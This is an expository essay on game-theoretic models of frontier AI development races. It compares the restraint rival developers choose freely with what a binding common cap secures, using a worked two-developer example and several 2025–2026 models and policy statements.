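# Voluntary and enforced restraint in a research race: when a binding cap changes the outcome

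## The race, the choice to hold back, and what a cap is

In a research race, several developers work toward the same powerful technology, and each gains by reaching it first. When the work is dangerous, each may have reason to slow down, but also to fear slowing down alone. Economists treat such a race as a game. They write down what each developer gains and loses at each speed, then work out which speeds the developers will choose, first when they are free to choose any speed and then when an outside authority limits them all.

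AI developers now face this problem. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable systems, verifiably did the same. It added that a pause by one lab alone would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less. That September, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without developers losing their commercial advantage. He called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it also covers unwilling companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes that passage and attacks it. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, replied that Anthropic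 and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall reprinted his reply in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

Behind their political dispute, Amodei and Sacks disagree about how much rivals would hold back if nobody made them, and how much restraint a limit on all of them would add. A model can at least make these questions precise.

### Speeds and payoffs

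Speed, written x, is how hard a developer pushes capability research, the work that makes its systems more powerful. It runs from 0, a full stop, to 1, the fastest the developer can go. Restraint is r = 1 − x, so a developer at speed 0.8 has a restraint of 0.2. Published models use similar scales. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) at every moment. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab chooses the share of its computing power that goes to capability research. Restraint is separate from safety work. A developer that doubles its safety staff and stays at speed 0.8 may well lower the risk, but its restraint is still 0.2.

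A small example makes the rest concrete. Take two developers, i and j, who choose their speeds once and at the same time. Developer i's payoff is

2x_i + (x_i − x_j) − x_i² − ½(x_i + x_j)²

and developer j's is the same with the letters swapped. The units are arbitrary, and the coefficients are there to keep the arithmetic easy; nobody estimated them from data. With one developer at speed 0.8 and the other at 0.6, the payoffs come to this:

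| Term | What it stands for | Developer at 0.8 | Developer at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x_i | own benefit | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| x_i − x_j | reward for being ahead | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| −x_i² | own cost | −0.64 | −0.36 |
| −½(x_i + x_j)² | shared harm | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Total | | 0.18 | −0.34 |

Own benefit is what a developer gains, regardless of what its rival does, from having better systems, such as revenue from new products or tools that make its staff more productive. It excludes any value customers get beyond the price they pay.

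The reward for being ahead depends only on the gap between the two developers' speeds, so it is zero when they move equally fast, and one developer's gain is the other's loss. In an AI race, it represents the customers, investors and researchers who go to the leader. Gan models the same incentive as a contest for a commercial prize, in which a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning. In the worked example, by contrast, a small lead earns a small reward and nobody takes everything. The first two terms sum to 3x_i − x_j, so a developer earns more when it speeds up, less when its rival does, and more when both speed up equally. Fudenberg and Koh build the same pattern into their firms' profits, but use capability instead of speed and exponential functions instead of linear ones.

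Own cost covers chips, electricity and salaries. The square makes each extra step more expensive than the last. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 costs 0.11, while going from 0.9 to 1 costs 0.19. Fudenberg and Koh leave this term out, so in their model only the danger gives a firm a reason to slow down.

Shared harm is the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) from a disaster that hits every developer, whoever causes it. Both developers in the table bear the full 0.98, even though the slower one did less to cause it. If both are at 0.5 and one speeds up to 0.6, the harm to each rises by 0.105, or 0.21 in total, but the developer that sped up counts only its own half. Gan calls this gap the hazard externality. It gives developers a reason to go too fast even if being ahead is worth nothing to them.

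The formula leaves out a great deal, including time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold (the state of alignment research, say) advances steadily, and danger begins only when the leading firm's capability exceeds it. The follower in that model adds no risk until it catches up, whereas every developer's speed adds to the danger in the worked example. The two developers in the worked example also start level and are equally good at research. This rules out what Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own account, calls "burning a lead", which means slowing down to work on safety for as long as one's head start lasts.

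The example also makes the generous assumption that both developers agree about how dangerous the race is. Carlsmith points out that an actor who doesn't think the risks are real may rush forward whatever anyone else does. The same thing happens in the example if one developer leaves the shared-harm term out of its calculations, because its payoff then keeps rising up to speed 1, whatever speed its rival chooses.

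### What free developers choose, and what would suit them better

A developer's best response is the speed that gives it the highest payoff, given its rivals' speeds. In the example, the best response to a rival at 0.6 is 0.8, which yields 0.18; speeds of 0.7 and 0.9 both yield 0.165. Going slower than 0.8 loses too much benefit and position, and going faster adds too much cost and harm.

The voluntary equilibrium, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, is a set of freely chosen speeds at which no developer can gain by changing its own speed while the others keep theirs. It need not be good for any of them. The speeds in the table are not an equilibrium. The developer at 0.8 cannot gain by changing, but the one at 0.6 would do better at about 0.73, and once it moved, the other would want to adjust as well. They stop adjusting when both are at 0.75.

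To find the joint optimum, suppose instead that the two developers choose one common speed to maximize their total payoff. The reward for being ahead drops out, since neither is ahead, and each developer now counts the whole harm. Each gets −1 if both go at full speed and 0.25 if both go at 0.5. The best common speed is one third.

"Optimum" here means best for the developers jointly, which may or may not be best for everyone else. Gan uses the same kind of benchmark, a single research share for every lab that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, and notes that it differs from a social optimum because it leaves out consumers' gains and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Including the public's losses from a disaster would make the best pace slower still, while including the harm to patients who wait longer for a cure would make it faster.

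Speeds are strategic substitutes if a developer speeds up when its rival slows, and strategic complements if it slows down too. They are substitutes in the worked example. When the rival drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the best response rises from 0.8 to 0.9, because the rival's caution has made the race safer and a little extra speed now does less harm. This result depends on the chosen formula and does not hold for all research races. In Gan's calibrated model, speeds are complements, so when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow part of the way to it.

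### What a cap does

A cap is a maximum speed set by an outside authority. It is also a minimum level of restraint, so "no faster than 0.5" and "restraint of at least 0.5" are the same rule. A cap that applies equally to every developer in the race is a common rule. Real proposals rarely specify a speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that included speed limits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* later highlighted one detail of the proposal, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new frontier model to build the next one. A compulsory wait is a cap in practice because it limits how fast one generation of models can follow another.

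In the simplest analysis, enforcement is exogenous, meaning that it is set outside the game and the developers take its level as given. Each developer then picks the best speed still open to it. If the authority caps everyone's speed at 0.5, a developer whose rival is at 0.5 would prefer to run at 0.83. Its payoff rises all the way up to 0.83, so its best permitted speed is 0.5. If its preferred speed were 0.4, it would choose 0.4.

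An exogenous cap differs from Anthropic's offer of June 2026, in which one company's restraint depends on what the others do. Anthropic noted that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates; assuming an exogenous cap treats all three as settled. It also assumes that developers can't lobby over the limit, which critics suspect them of doing. The American Conservative, for example, complains that Amodei's rules would protect large incumbents like Anthropic from newcomers. The assumption is still useful because it isolates the question of what a limit would change if it held. Whether a government could or should create such a limit is a separate question.

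A cap binds a developer that would go faster without it. Otherwise it is slack. In the worked example, a common cap of 0.9 is slack because two uncapped developers each settle at 0.75, while a common cap of 0.5 binds both. Whether a cap binds can also depend on the rival's speed. A cap of 0.8 is slack for a developer whose rival runs at 0.75, but if something else holds the rival to 0.3, the developer would like to run at 0.9, so the cap binds.

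The restraint a rule actually secures, called its enforcement level, can also differ from the restraint its written limit requires. Suppose a law sets the limit at 0.5, but inspectors can't tell a lab running at 0.5 from one running at 0.8, and everybody knows it. The law requires restraint of 0.5, but its enforcement level is 0.2. Developers would have shown restraint of 0.25 without the law, so it is slack. A milder limit of 0.7 that inspectors can fully enforce would slow the race more.

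An agreement may also set no limit on speed. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not address the pace of development. The audits may still make the work safer, but as a restraint the accord has an enforcement level of zero, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

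### Three meanings of "competitive disadvantage"

The competitive disadvantage of restraint is what a developer loses by being slower than its rivals. People arguing over regulation often use the term for different losses, and a cap does not affect all of them in the same way.

Most often they mean position lost to rivals that the same rule would cover. For an American lab facing an American law, these are the other American labs. About 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies said in a July 2026 statement, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*, that each company has strong competitive reasons not to slow down alone. In its stock-market prospectus, quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies list nearly everything that might go wrong in such a document,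 so the warning is weak evidence of how large the loss would be. In the worked example, a developer that drops to 0.5 while its rival stays at 0.75 loses 0.25 through the reward for being ahead, but it loses nothing through that reward if a common cap brings both to 0.5.

A lab can also lose position to rivals outside the rule, such as a company in another country. Anthropic's essay warns that a slowdown which lets the least cautious actors catch up could leave everyone less safe. Carlsmith has more hope for domestic regulation than for international restraint, though he is fairly pessimistic about both, and he expects restraint in one country to have limited effect while another country is less restrained. When rivals are outside the rule, the cap itself can cause the loss. If a law holds one developer to 0.5 and a foreign rival runs at 0.8, the developer is 0.3 behind, and tightening the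 law widens the gap.

The remaining loss is the gain a developer forgoes by not cheating in secret. Anthropic calls the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, and it observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A compliant developer can suffer this loss even while level with everyone else. With both developers at a cap of 0.5, each gets 0.25. If one secretly runs at 0.83, it gets about 0.42 and its honest rival falls to −0.47. About 0.33 of the rival's fall is lost position and 0.39 is added danger. Every compliant developer passes up the 0.17 that the cheat gains. A common cap does not by itself remove that temptation, and in this example it adds to it. Moving from 0.5 to the best available speed gains a developer only 0.09 against a rival running uncapped at 0.75, compared with 0.17 against a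 rival at the cap, so the better the cap works on one developer, the more the other gains by breaking it.

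## How much restraint rivals choose when they are free

Without a cap there is nothing to cheat on, and each developer simply runs at its best response.

### Solving the worked example

Suppose developer i raises its speed slightly. Its own benefit grows at a rate of 2 and its reward for being ahead at a rate of 1. Its own cost grows at a rate of 2x_i, and the shared harm it suffers grows at a rate of x_i + x_j. Speeding up pays as long as the gains exceed the losses, so the best response is the speed at which they are equal:

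3 = 2x_i + (x_i + x_j), which gives x_i = 1 − x_j/3

The two developers are identical, so in equilibrium x = 1 − x/3, and both race at 0.75, which is a restraint of 0.25. Each gains 1.5 in own benefit and nothing for being ahead, and loses 0.56 to own cost and 1.13 to shared harm, for a net payoff of −0.19. Each would have got zero if both had stayed at a full stop.

If both developers run at the same speed x, each gets 2x − 3x², where one x² is the developer's own cost and the other two are shared harm. This is highest at x = 1/3, the joint optimum, where each gets 0.33. Free developers therefore run more than twice as fast as would be best for them jointly.

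The two causes are the reward for being ahead, although neither rival ends up ahead, and the hazard externality. The table shows what happens when only one operates.

| What pushes speed above the joint optimum | Speed of each | Restraint of each | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes (voluntary equilibrium) | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Hazard externality only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Reward for being ahead only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
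| Neither (joint optimum) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Either the prize for leading or the externality alone keeps the developers at a speed of 0.5. Removing the prize would therefore help a lot, but they would still go 50 percent faster than they would jointly like. The share of the gap that competition explains depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first lowers speed by 0.25, which is 60 percent of the gap. Removing it after the externality closes only 40 percent.

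Greater danger slows free developers in this example. If the shared harm were twice as large at every speed, they would race at 0.5 instead of 0.75. But the joint optimum would also fall, to 0.2, so they would be racing at two and a half times the joint optimum.

In some other models, danger does not slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the AI race as a question of when to deploy. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff but cancels out of the condition that sets the timing, so a bigger catastrophe does not deter deployment. That makes sense if a player faces the same disaster whether it or its rival deploys. In the worked example, a developer's own speed adds to the harm, so slowing down makes it somewhat safer and the harm still affects how fast it chooses to go. How much danger restrains real labs depends largely on whether slowing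 down lowers a lab's own risk or only changes whose system causes the disaster.

### When one developer holds back alone

If one developer holds itself to one third while its rival stays free, the rival's best response is to speed up to 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. The restrained developer's payoff falls from −0.19 to −0.75, and the rival's rises to 0.80.

Nearly all of the loss comes through the reward for being ahead. By slowing from 0.75 to one third, the restrained developer gives up 0.83 of its own benefit, but this is almost exactly offset by savings of 0.45 in its own cost and 0.38 in shared harm. It also loses 0.56 by being 0.56 behind. More than half of the total loss comes from the rival's reaction. Had the rival stayed at 0.75, the restrained developer would have ended with a payoff of −0.45.

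If only one developer slows to one third, total speed drops from 1.5 to 1.22, whereas it would drop to 0.67 if both did. The lone developer achieves only a third of the slowdown of a common rule because it is one of two developers and its rival speeds up by a third of the amount it slows down. The reduction in shared harm is 42 percent of what a common rule would achieve. This share is larger because harm grows with the square of total speed, so the first cuts in speed reduce harm the most.

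This kind of restraint raises the sum of the two payoffs to 0.05, from −0.38 when both race. But the rival gains more than the whole improvement, and the developer that holds back ends up worse off than when both race. An altruistic developer might accept that loss, but one that maximizes its own payoff would go back to racing.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety offsets one unit of capability, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s. If it fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each loser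 gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium takes one comparison. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added ε to its risk of disaster. The two sides balance at

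s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster goes from 50 to 80 percent.

Cutting safety gives no team an advantage, because all teams cut it equally and each of the n teams still wins with probability 1/n. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) writes the average payoff in a form that makes the loss easy to compute. With two teams and full enmity, each team has an average payoff of 0.25 when both race at a safety level of 0.5, and would have 0.5 if both chose full safety.

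One proposal is for firms to pledge in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI, so that losing the race matters less. If they pledged half the prize to causes they value as much as their own winnings, the effective enmity would halve, and racing teams would choose twice the safety level, up to full safety. The pledge doesn't limit speed, but it works only if firms believe that the eventual winner will pay.

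Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that sharing information about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. When teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. With two teams and μ and e at 1, the risk averaged over all possible leads is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when no team knows any capabilities.

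The number of teams and the value of winning remain central in later models. The 2013 model is not calibrated to realistic values, so it cannot be used to distinguish a mild race from a severe one.

### Why Gan's racing labs refuse to wait

Gan attempts this for AI. Three labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Labs that race put 50 percent into capability research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe before then.

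Lab n maximizes

exp(−(1/N) Σ H(x_m)) × e^(−rT(x_n)) × (Π p_n + B)

The first factor is the probability that everyone survives. H is the cumulative hazard along a lab's path, the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period, and each of the N labs contributes one Nth of the industry's total. The second factor discounts the payoff for the T months the lab takes to finish. The third is what a surviving lab owns, which is an enterprise value B plus a commercial prize Π that it wins with probability p_n. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two equally placed rivals wins with probability 55 percent.

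Slowing down can reduce the hazard because safety research continues in the meantime, so the lab knows more when it reaches each level of capability. But it also lengthens exposure to the hazard at each level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, which is the fall in cumulative hazard when the path takes one month longer.

If one of three level labs takes the extra month alone, it loses about 0.25 percent of its expected payoff to discounting and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize get worse, for a total of 2.75 percent. It carries only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay brings only a third of the reduction that all three would achieve together. A racing lab will therefore accept the month only if the full reduction is worth at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If all three delay together, their odds don't change and they get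 the full reduction, so they accept the month if that reduction is worth more than the 0.25 percent they lose to discounting.

With a hurdle of 8.3 percent, racing labs refuse any month of delay that would take less than 0.083 off the cumulative hazard. When the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which means a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a reduction of 0.083 lowers that risk by about two percentage points. In general the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

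The contest for the prize supplies 7.5 of the 8.3 points, but as in the worked example, its share depends on which cause is removed first. Without the contest, labs would put 0.33 percent of their computing power into research and the risk would be 12 percent. With the contest but without the hazard externality, they would put in 3.1 percent and the risk would be 33 percent. Labs that coordinated would reduce the risk to about 6 percent. The contest therefore accounts for 91 percent of the gap in risk if it is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second. The two causes multiply each other because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

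### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan then limits one lab's research to the coordinated share, 0.06 percent of its computing power, and lets the other two respond. They cut research from 50 to 35 percent of theirs, and catastrophe risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The proportion is similar for milder restraint. If one lab cuts research to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent, which is 30 percent of the drop that a 10 percent limit on all three would achieve.

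Most of the improvement comes from removing the restrained lab's own share of the danger. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent research, Gan's formula would put the risk at about 61 percent, so their reaction lowers it by only about four more points.

The restrained lab would finish the takeoff period after 69 months and its rivals after about 20. By Gan's contest formula, this cuts the lab's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about one in a hundred. Its overall payoff falls by roughly a fifth, even after allowing for the better chance that everyone survives, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. The pattern matches the worked example, except that here the rivals slow down instead of speeding up.

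### What the numbers rest on

These results rest on assumed quantities, not measured ones. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgment. He also assumes a discount rate and sets the prize at half of the industry's value. Most importantly, he assumes that racing labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to research, then solves for the contest strength that would make this an equilibrium. The 8.3 percent is therefore how strong the incentive to race would have to be for labs facing a 75 percent risk to still choose 50 percent research. It is not evidence that real labs compete this fiercely.

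The result depends heavily on how much a head start matters. If it mattered half as much, racing labs would cut research from 50 to 8 percent and the risk would fall to 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would go to 95 percent, the most the model allows. If safety research taught the labs nothing, an extra month would only add exposure, and neither racing labs nor coordinating ones would slow down. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, so someone who believes that safety work depends on having the more advanced models should put less weight on these figures.

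Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 percent. He refits the model so that labs still choose 50 percent research, which now requires a much weaker incentive to race. A racing lab accepts a month's delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 1.7 percent, about 7 times the cut required under coordination, compared with 33 times before. The gap in risk between racing and coordinating shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest explains 44 percent of that gap, averaged over the two orders of removal, down from 65 percent.

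If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past 50 percent research, even if nobody gains anything by leading. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the full-speed risk in the model, but they are close enough to the threshold to matter. A lab leader who believes them may be racing mainly because the danger looks small and falls largely on others, in which case ending the rivalry would do little to slow that leader.

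### More firms, and races that nobody wants to win

The results also depend on the number of labs. In Gan's baseline, the racing hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Research rises from 11 percent with two labs to 50 percent with three and the 95 percent maximum with four. Each new lab is one more rival to take the prize from. It also reduces every lab's share of the hazard, because Gan assumes that when all labs move at the same speed, the industry's total hazard is the same however many there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he computed, which have up to five labs.

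Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different set-up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work.) In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes into speed, which raises the risk of "doom" if someone reaches AGI.

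They also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that gets there, but the firms race anyway. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to be the winner. Likewise, in the worked example, racing leaves each developer with −0.19, and both would prefer that neither had started. But a developer that stops completely while its rival stays at 0.75 ends with −1.03, because it still bears the harm and is far behind.

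This helps explain how the head of an AI company can warn about the technology, ask for regulation and keep building. In the model, a self-interested firm would do all three, so the combination is weak evidence about sincerity either way, though critics often treat it as proof of bad faith.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Above the critical number, more resources increase the risk, while below it they can reduce the risk, presumably because firms spend part of the extra resources on protecting the value of winning. A tax on computing power could therefore make the outcome more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

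Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about unilateral restraint than the one from the worked example. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Credibility matters because a firm that could quietly return to racing would give its rivals no reason to change.

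In the worked example, the power to commit would have the opposite effect. A developer that could commit to a speed in advance, knowing its rival would respond, would choose full speed. The rival would then slow to 0.67. The committed developer's payoff would be −0.06, better than its equilibrium payoff of −0.19, while the rival's would fall to −0.83.

### Why models disagree about how rivals respond

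Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer supplied the general test in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), a study of ordinary firms. The test is whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers its rivals' marginal profit, meaning what they would gain by acting slightly more aggressively themselves. The firms' actions are strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain and strategic complements if it raises it. The paper also showed that either case can arise, whether firms compete on price or on quantity.

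For a developer in the worked example, the marginal payoff from speed is 3 − 3x_i − x_j. It falls as the rival speeds up, solely because of the squared harm term, so the two speeds are substitutes. Suppose instead that every unit of speed, by either developer, added a constant 1.5 to the harm. Both would still race at 0.75, but neither would react if the other slowed. Whether one developer's caution leads the other to speed up thus depends on whether an extra step is more dangerous when others are also moving fast, which is very hard to measure.

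In Gan's model, the shared danger does not change how rivals respond when one lab slows. The slowdown makes rivals more likely to survive to enjoy whatever they win. This raises the value of speed and the value of avoiding a catastrophe in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. The slowdown can therefore change a rival's choice only through the odds of winning the prize.

Those odds can lead a lab to speed up or slow down. A lab with a very small chance of winning gains little from a head start, and a lab that is almost sure to win has little left to gain, so the incentive to speed up is strongest in between. In Gan's baseline, it peaks at a one-in-three chance, which is what each of three evenly matched labs has. A small slowdown by one lab therefore barely changes what the others do. A drastic slowdown raises each rival's odds to nearly one half, which is past the peak, so they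 slow down too. If the prize were less than three times the enterprise value, the peak would be higher, and rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. In general, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the ratio of the prize to the enterprise value, Π/B, exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. This always holds for two labs, but four labs need a prize more than eight times the enterprise value.

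Some models assume that rivals' choices of restraint are complements. In the 2013 race with known capabilities, the leader only has to stay just ahead, so if the runner-up took more care, the leader could too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that a rival's progress never lowers, and may raise, the proportional gain a firm gets from its own. When the danger is small compared with the profits, their firms keep going whatever the rival does. When it is large, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. They connect this to a discussion at Davos in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. Such statements describe complements, but they are weak evidence, since it is easy to promise restraint on a condition that nobody expects to hold.

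A slowdown could also change what rivals believe. In the worked example and in Gan's model, everyone knows how dangerous the race is. If real labs are unsure, a leading lab that stops at a great loss to itself might persuade the others that it has seen something alarming. They might then slow down too, even if they would otherwise speed up when a rival slows. But they might equally conclude that the leading lab had run into technical trouble.

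Whether rivals speed up or slow down affects the value of acting alone less than one might expect. In the worked example, one developer's restraint would achieve half of the common rule's cut in total speed if the rival did not react, and the rival's acceleration reduces that to a third. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint would achieve about 20 percent of the common rule's cut in risk if rivals did not react, and their slowing raises that to 27 percent. The fraction is still smaller in Gan's model, mostly because the lab is one of three instead of one of two. The rivals' slowing does not make restraint profitable for the lone lab either.

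These figures are all for developers that choose a pace and keep to it. In the dynamic model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can watch each other and change pace as they go, so each can back its own restraint with a threat to resume racing.

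## When voluntary restraint can sustain itself

A threat to resume racing can sustain restraint even in the worked example, if the developers play it repeatedly. Suppose both start at 0.5, and each switches permanently to 0.75 once the other exceeds 0.5. A developer that cheats by running at 0.83 gains 0.17 in that round. In every later round it gets −0.19 instead of 0.25, a loss of 0.44. Cheating therefore brings no overall gain if the developer gives each round at least 28 percent of the weight it gives the one before. If a breach took two rounds to detect, the threshold would be 53 percent.

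Racing at 0.75 in every round is also an equilibrium, because neither developer gains by slowing down while the other races. The same payoffs can produce a race or mutual restraint. A cap of 0.5 would change the outcome a great deal if the developers were racing, but not at all if they were already restraining themselves.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Restraint can also sustain itself in a single round if the danger jumps once either developer exceeds a certain speed. In the table, each developer can choose only a speed of 0.5 or 0.75. The last column adds a loss of 0.3 for both developers if either exceeds 0.5, perhaps because that developer's systems then outrun the available safeguards.

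| Own speed | Rival's speed | Payoff in the worked example | Payoff with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.19 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.28 | −0.58 |

Without the extra loss, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would be better off at 0.5. With the extra loss, a developer no longer gains by racing if its rival stays at 0.5. It still gains by racing if its rival races, because the rival has already triggered the loss. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. Both remain equilibria when the developers can choose any speed, as long as the extra loss exceeds 0.17. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

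Both developers prefer the slow equilibrium, but a developer that holds back while its rival races gets the worst payoff in the table. With these numbers, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 40 percent likely to do the same. If the extra loss were 1 instead of 0.3, a 10 percent chance would be enough.

Writers on AI disagree about which of the two games the race resembles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma between countries. Each country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so a country that slows down alone to improve safety becomes less secure. The formula has no term for a disaster, because the paper treats defeat as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a later one. Without such a term, a country in the model has no reason to avoid racing, even if its opponent has paused. *The Manhattan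 Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, is so dangerous that states would rather cooperate as long as their rivals do.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give formulas for where one game turns into the other. Two states choose to race or to pause. A pause is temporary, and one state still eventually wins, but safely. Racing improves a state's odds of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. When the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, the only equilibrium is a race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times there are two equilibria, and above 8.9 times both states pause. These thresholds assume that capability largely decides who wins. If luck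 matters twice as much, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Voluntary restraint in such a model depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and summits since 2023 as signs that this belief is growing. These show concern, but they are weak evidence of what a government would give up because of it.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with a simpler test. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The test leaves out how bad it would be to lose, since a developer that races against a paused rival can't lose. But the worse it is to lose, the surer a developer must be of its rival before it pauses. One reader objected that leaders may value winning more than the post allows, if they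 expect advanced AI to save them from dying of old age. That would raise the chance of disaster needed to make a pause stable.

### How two firms can pace each other

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models what happens after a firm breaks a pause and keeps its lead, which a single choice between racing and pausing leaves out. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a lead lasts until the rival makes it up. The leading firm's capability becomes dangerous above a safety threshold, which rises at a constant rate g, slower than a firm's full speed. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If the leader stops after passing the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up.

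Until a disaster strikes, firm i earns profit at a rate of

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability and A_j its rival's. The numbers α and β measure how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit and how strongly its rival's progress lowers it, and α is the larger.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always goes at full speed. A pacing firm sets its speed according to the firms' positions. When two firms are level at the threshold, both move at speed g, which keeps them there. If they are slightly above it, they stop and wait. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, which adds no danger. The leader chooses when to wait for it. By waiting, the leader gives up its lead, and in return its rival will then pace as well.

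For illustration, suppose that α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, and that the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) is the same at any distance above the threshold. If time is in years, a year of full-speed research raises a firm's own profit by about 35 percent and cuts its rival's by about 18 percent.

If two level firms race together instead of pacing together, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 a year. When the hazard is below 0.05, this extra growth outweighs the profits they expect to lose to the danger. A firm that races can secure at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does, so pacing breaks down. Both firms prefer the race, so they face no dilemma. The public may not prefer it, because the firms count only their own lost profits.

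A leader that slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α, or 0.15 a year, which is more than it would give up if the rival slowed in return. If the hazard is above 0.15, the leader still gains by slowing. Pacing then remains an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens does not.

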